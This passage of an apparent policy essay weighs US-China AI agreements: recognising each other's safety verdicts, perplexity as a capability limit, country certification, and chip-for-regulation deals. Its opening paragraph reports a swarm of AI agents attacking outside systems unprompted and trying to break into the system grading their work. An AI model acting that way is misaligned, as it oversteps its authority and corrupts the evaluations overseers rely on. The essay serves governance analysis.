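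Amodei's example of what people fear is from the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would spread across borders, so neither government could treat the risk as the other's problem.

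The fear that one mistake would be fatal could be a much stronger motive than market access has been for exporters. It also gives B a better reason to be honest than any promise in a treaty. If both governments shared this fear, they might cooperate even without sales, savings or mutual trust.

But fear mainly makes the treaty more valuable, which raises R. R cancels out when A compares recognition with joint testing, so a larger R gives A no reason to choose recognition. It does make joint testing easier to accept, because a state that might refuse to expose secrets worth 2 when it values restraint at 1.5 has much less reason to refuse when it values restraint at 10. Fear also increases L, which gives A more reason to examine B's evidence itself. If the possible harm is ten times as great, A should accept B's verdict only if q is below about 0.2%.

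B could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still approve a project that A would have stopped. Suppose B expects to gain 20 if the project succeeds and to lose 800 if it ends in catastrophe. On average, B gains by going ahead as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.4%. But if A would be harmed by B's success as well as by a catastrophe, it would not want B to take any of that risk.

An honest regulator can also make mistakes. Investigators could conclude that something had gone wrong with the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX without finding that the agency intended harm. A regulator that fears a disaster may work harder, but it will still lack a reliable test for a kind of danger that nobody yet understands.

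*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that verification could be crucial, because a state that held back alone could be at a strategic disadvantage. Amodei makes global coordination the last of three steps, to be attempted as far as possible while keeping in mind that compliance is hard to check. He takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously but still cares who is ahead, arguing that coordinated slowing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

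The fear argument is strongest when neither side will allow inspections and the only alternative to recognition is an unrestricted race. A might then accept a fairly unreliable verdict from B, since even a lax regulator would stop some dangerous projects. But if both governments were that afraid, they would also have a strong reason to allow inspections.

### The dispute over perplexity

Before accepting B's verdict, A would need to know which projects required one. A treaty would therefore need a way to measure how capable a model was, or was likely to become. In late 2026, two American companies that both wanted to slow development could not agree on how to measure capability.

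In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further to follow instructions or solve problems. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is

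e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A lower number means better prediction.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published several years of its own results to start the discussion. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, so disclosing even one number per model caused some of the loss represented by s in the payoff model.

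In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from practice at tasks such as writing code. Developers could therefore game a limit on loss, and would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

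Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity in OpenAI's own figures, although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A treaty that required a safety verdict only for models with clearly lower perplexity than GPT-4 could therefore have exempted GPT-5.2. Perplexity fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the same limit would have covered GPT-6.2.

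Comparing different developers' models is also difficult. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 40. If the first divides the passage into 20 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity about 7.4. If the second divides it into 25 shorter tokens, its average loss is 1.6 and its perplexity about 5. The second model appears better only because it splits the text differently. Governments could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still have to agree on the test passages and make sure no developer had trained on them. To compare a Chinese developer's model with an American developer's, they would also need passages in a fair mixture of languages.

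Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful, especially for tracking one developer's progress over time. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure on which to base limits. Their support suggests that perplexity could be one part of a common yardstick, though not the only part.

One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to make their models more capable, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. That requires a rule for separating such work from safety research and product development, and companies would have an incentive to relabel their projects. Westover and Sheffield accept that any workable rule will misclassify some activities, and would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little.

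Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would need deep access to check these figures. Testing models' abilities directly is not an easy alternative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

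OpenAI and Anthropic work under the same government, share many fears, and were willing to publish figures that competitors could use. Their disagreement was fairly friendly and they may settle it. The United States and China would start with less trust and would also have to agree on where to set the limit, which is partly a judgement about how much risk to take. If they could not agree, one would think that some of the other's honest approvals should have been refused.

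*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that like-minded countries set safety thresholds together, because thresholds reflect their values and appetite for risk. For the United States and China, it suggests cooperation on matters such as incident response plans. The two governments took a step of this kind in September 2026, when they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both described their planned dialogue only as a chance to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

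## Proposals that tie trade or chips to certified AI safety

The United States and China would save little by accepting each other's approvals for frontier AI development, and neither would gain much access to the other's market. Several researchers have therefore proposed creating a commercial incentive. Under their plans, countries could trade freely in AI products, or buy the most advanced chips, only if they regulated AI development well enough to satisfy other countries.

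### How a country would earn a certificate

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would work like this:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
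3. The organisation examines the law and the regulator, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.
5. They may also refuse to sell chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Suppose a Korean company wants to train a frontier model. Under the standards that Trager and colleagues sketch, Korea would have to license any project above a threshold such as 10^24 operations. The company would first tell the Korean regulator about its training data and hardware, and the regulator would decide whether the project could go ahead. Japan would not review that decision, but it would admit products made with the model only while Korea remained certified. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

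If Korea lost its certificate, companies well outside the AI industry could suffer. Members would require any AI used in developing an imported product to come from a certified country. A Korean carmaker that had used a Korean model to design its brakes could therefore lose its Japanese sales. This would give Korea a commercial reason to regulate even a model that never left its developer's data centre. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) gives no such reason, because it affects only products that companies want to sell abroad.

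Japan would find the ban hard to enforce because customs officers can't tell from a car which AI helped design it. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certifiers trace timber through every company that handles it, but they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Importers would probably have to rely on the carmaker's own declaration.

World trade rules might allow such a ban, because they let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Trager and colleagues are more cautious about whether these exceptions cover how a product was made, which matters here because the car itself may be safe.

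Under the plan, small countries could save money by asking the organisation to monitor their AI companies, since ten governments could share one team of experts instead of each hiring their own. The United States and China would run their own regulators and would not need this service.

### Who judges in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues borrowed their design from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) set minimum standards for aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering.

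| System | Who judges the country | Who judges each aircraft, ship, bank or AI project | Who can penalise the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO | National aviation authorities | States that bar its airlines |
| Shipping | IMO | National maritime authorities | Ports that detain or refuse its ships |
| Finance | FATF | National financial supervisors | Governments and banks that act on FATF's lists of countries with weak controls |
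| Trager and colleagues' plan | International AI Organization | National AI regulators | States that bar imports or withhold chips |

ICAO examines how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the results, but it does not approve aircraft. The FAA also makes its own assessments, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards.

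Under the AI plan, states would accept each other's decisions on AI development as long as an outside body had approved the regulator that made them. The FDA similarly judged whether European inspectorates were capable before using their reports. But the FDA can read the report on a particular factory, and can send its own inspectors if it has doubts. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a "firewall" that keeps technical secrets from the international organisation. The organisation could check a regulator's laws, staff and enforcement record, but it might be unable to tell whether the regulator had been right to approve a particular model.

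The existing bodies have a fairly good record. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% to 76% between 2012 and 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Similarly, a country could adopt every AI standard and still approve a dangerous project.

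An import ban, like a refusal to recognise Korea's safety approval, would not protect Japan from a Korean model that had escaped control. It would help only if the threat of a ban had already made Korea's regulator stricter.

Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect arms control to take longer. If its regulator refused a project, a government could therefore move the project into a military programme without endangering the country's certificate.

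### When the threat of a ban would work

Suppose, using invented figures, that a certificate is worth $50 billion in trade to a country, and that the country would gain $10 billion by approving a doubtful project. If it sees a 10% chance of losing the certificate over the approval, its expected loss is $5 billion, which is less than the gain, so it approves the project. It has a financial reason to refuse only if it sees a chance above 20%, and a risk that high may be hard to create if auditors cannot examine the model.

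The other members must also be willing to carry out the threat. They could stop buying from a small country at little cost, but a ban on American or Chinese products would hurt their own manufacturers and consumers, so each member would prefer to leave the sanctions to the others.

Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that have already put the trade bans into their own law, so that the bans would take effect unless governments acted to stop them. But they warn that if an important market left the scheme, others might follow. Suppose a country spends $20 billion to comply because it would otherwise lose $40 billion in sales to members. If a large market leaves and the potential loss falls to $15 billion, that country will want to leave too, which makes membership less valuable for the next one. The United States or China could probably start this chain of departures by leaving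 alone.

A smaller group of friendly countries could start sooner and would trust each other's judgement more. Trager and colleagues consider this a possible first step, but think excluded countries would be less likely to see the group's standards as legitimate or to follow them.

### Chips in return for regulation

Governments can withhold chips more easily than they can trace which AI helped to design a car, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its allies form a group whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and work together to stop outsiders from developing high-risk systems. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models. At the time, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

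Each member would judge its own developers' projects. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members' systems, members would assess each other, and powerful members could also use their intelligence services. O'Keefe recognises that governments might be lenient towards their leading companies for security reasons. They might be even less willing to restrain their own projects.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) set out a more gradual route that could take decades. Countries would first regulate their own developers. An International AI Agency would then bring their rules into line and monitor them. Eventually, under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country could not avoid the standards by stockpiling chips, because newer chips would soon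 outperform its stock.

Belfield also describes chips that would stop working unless another party kept renewing their digital permission. In a more elaborate version, a large training run could begin only after several parties approved it electronically. Belfield presents these features as ways to discourage smuggling. But if the United States and China both had to approve a training run, either could veto it, and neither would have to accept the other's verdict.

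Countries that want advanced chips but cannot make them have the most to gain. In return, they would have to regulate their developers and refuse to pass chips on to outsiders. Chipmakers would lose some sales. The United States already has the chips, so its main benefit would be that no member could attract developers by becoming a "compute haven" with lax rules.

China would probably stay outside at first. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-China rivalry, China's objections to chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. O'Keefe would open membership to most countries willing to follow the rules, but leaves undecided whether to admit only democracies. Without China, the chip plans would mainly help allies rely on each other's regulators, which allies were already more willing to do than rivals.

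### What the two leading countries need

China has little need for American models because its own developers publish good ones, but it wants American chips. The United States wants China to stop dangerous projects and could, in principle, offer chips in exchange.

Suppose American chips are worth 8 to China, and China would lose 5 by regulating honestly. The United States values the resulting restraint at 12, but would lose 9 because the chips would help China catch up. Each country would gain 3 by exchanging chips for regulation, so both should agree. If the American loss from China's faster progress rose to 13, the United States would refuse. The United States therefore has a strong reason not to make the offer that would tempt China most.

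*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that governments' incentives may depend heavily on the gap between the leading country and the next. The United States could risk selling some chips if it had a large lead, but it might feel little need for a treaty. If its lead were small, it would have more reason both to want Chinese restraint and to fear what China would do with the chips.

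China could also wait until it no longer needed American chips. Suppose access to them is worth $20 billion a year to China, and honest regulation would cost it $60 billion in total. If China expects to take five years to make equally good chips, access until then is worth $100 billion and it should accept regulation in exchange. It should refuse if it expects to take only two years, because access would then be worth $40 billion. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency in advanced chips. O'Keefe warned that if China became self-sufficient, the plan would be much weaker unless China joined.

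### What Washington has tried

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a government version of these plans. It offered the best American models and large clusters of chips to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The rule divided the world into close allies, countries under an American arms embargo, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It offered a better deal to friendly and neutral countries but not to the main rival, China, which was in the embargoed group.

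American companies and partner governments protested against the rule. Even countries that might have qualified for chips disliked having to meet American conditions. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trager and colleagues had hoped governments would settle the structure of an international AI regime within six months of a summit in late 2023, but as of early December 2026 no organisation of the kind they proposed exists.

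American policy has instead moved back and forth on sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, stopped refusing licences by default for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to review applications case by case. The conditions include enough supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States and checks on who uses the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. China could not meet any of these conditions by regulating its AI developers more strictly.

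In May, BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Chinese developers could still rent computing power from other companies' data centres abroad, but a new rule restricted this from 19 November. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around its chip controls by using the chips remotely.

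Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys American chips and rents them to a company from Shanghai. Under the new rule, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the centre will supply its Chinese customers combined with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H200 chips. The operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked data centres. A centre already over the limit has 90 days to get a licence, or it may face export restrictions.

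The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying American companies, whose suppliers need only report such sales. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence even if its safety record is excellent, while a nearby American competitor may not.

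The United States must think Chinese companies still want its chips, since it restricted renting them. It also has considerable power over data centres in other countries, which may have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips. But it is using that power to keep computing away from China, and offers China no way to earn access through stricter safety decisions. Even if it did make such an offer, American rules have changed so often that China would have good reason to keep developing its own chips.

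### Sharing the benefits of AI

Governments could also offer something other than chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished models, or some of the money made from AI. A leading country could make any of these conditional on the recipient following safety standards.

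Scholefield and colleagues expect benefit-sharing to appeal mainly to countries behind the frontier. Many of these have no frontier project to restrain, so the leading countries could end up sharing benefits in return for promises that require the recipients to give up almost nothing. The leading countries would gain more by sharing benefits with a country that might otherwise let foreign developers train dangerous models in its data centres.

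A rival might also take fewer risks if it expected a share of the winner's gains. Dennis and colleagues suggest that promising a share could make losing the race less harmful, but they caution that sharing technology could bring the weaker country close enough to make racing worthwhile. Sharing money would carry less of this risk, though it would not compensate China for falling behind militarily. The leader might also stop paying once it was far ahead, leaving a country that had given up its own project more dependent than before.

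The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions so that they can avoid collisions. AI tools for defending computer networks might be shared in the same way. These tools would be useful for safety but weak as a bargaining offer, because attacks can spread across borders and the United States would therefore have some reason to share them even if China promised nothing in return.

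### A shared saving and a threat

An MRA removes a cost that companies already pay. If exporters in each of two countries spend $1 billion a year on repeated tests, recognition can save them a total of $2 billion a year, and both countries are better off.

A trade ban pressures a country to join by threatening it with a new loss. Suppose members threaten a country with $10 billion in lost exports unless it spends $4 billion on regulation. It joins to avoid the larger loss, but it ends up worse off than before the threat unless the regulation brings it at least $4 billion in safety benefits. It also has a reason to find other customers so that it can leave later.

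Defenders of exclusion can reply that it still works. Ports turn away ships from countries with poor safety oversight, which gives those governments a strong reason to improve it. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. However, governments may accept such enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

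Belfield has a better reply for China. The United States already restricts chip sales to it, so an agreement that let China buy more in return for verified safety would leave it better off than it is now. But China could see this as a demand that it accept verification to have an unfair restriction removed.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI have impeded progress towards an international safety framework. The two governments still agreed on their incident channel in September 2026, while chip controls were in force, but that channel requires much less of China than a treaty on AI development would.

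Any reward also has to encourage honest verdicts. Trade pressure probably hurried Canada into approving the Gulfstream jets, and chips could have a similar effect on a Chinese regulator. If China received a shipment of chips for every project its regulator approved, the regulator would have a reason to approve more projects.

The United States could avoid this by offering chips in exchange for access to the evidence. China would receive the same number of chips whether its regulator approved a project or stopped it, provided American inspectors could see how the regulator had decided. But China would then have to expose some of the secrets it wanted to protect. The United States would also sometimes send chips to China just after a regulator there had found a project too dangerous to continue, and it would need a way to make sure the developer did not use the chips to restart the project.
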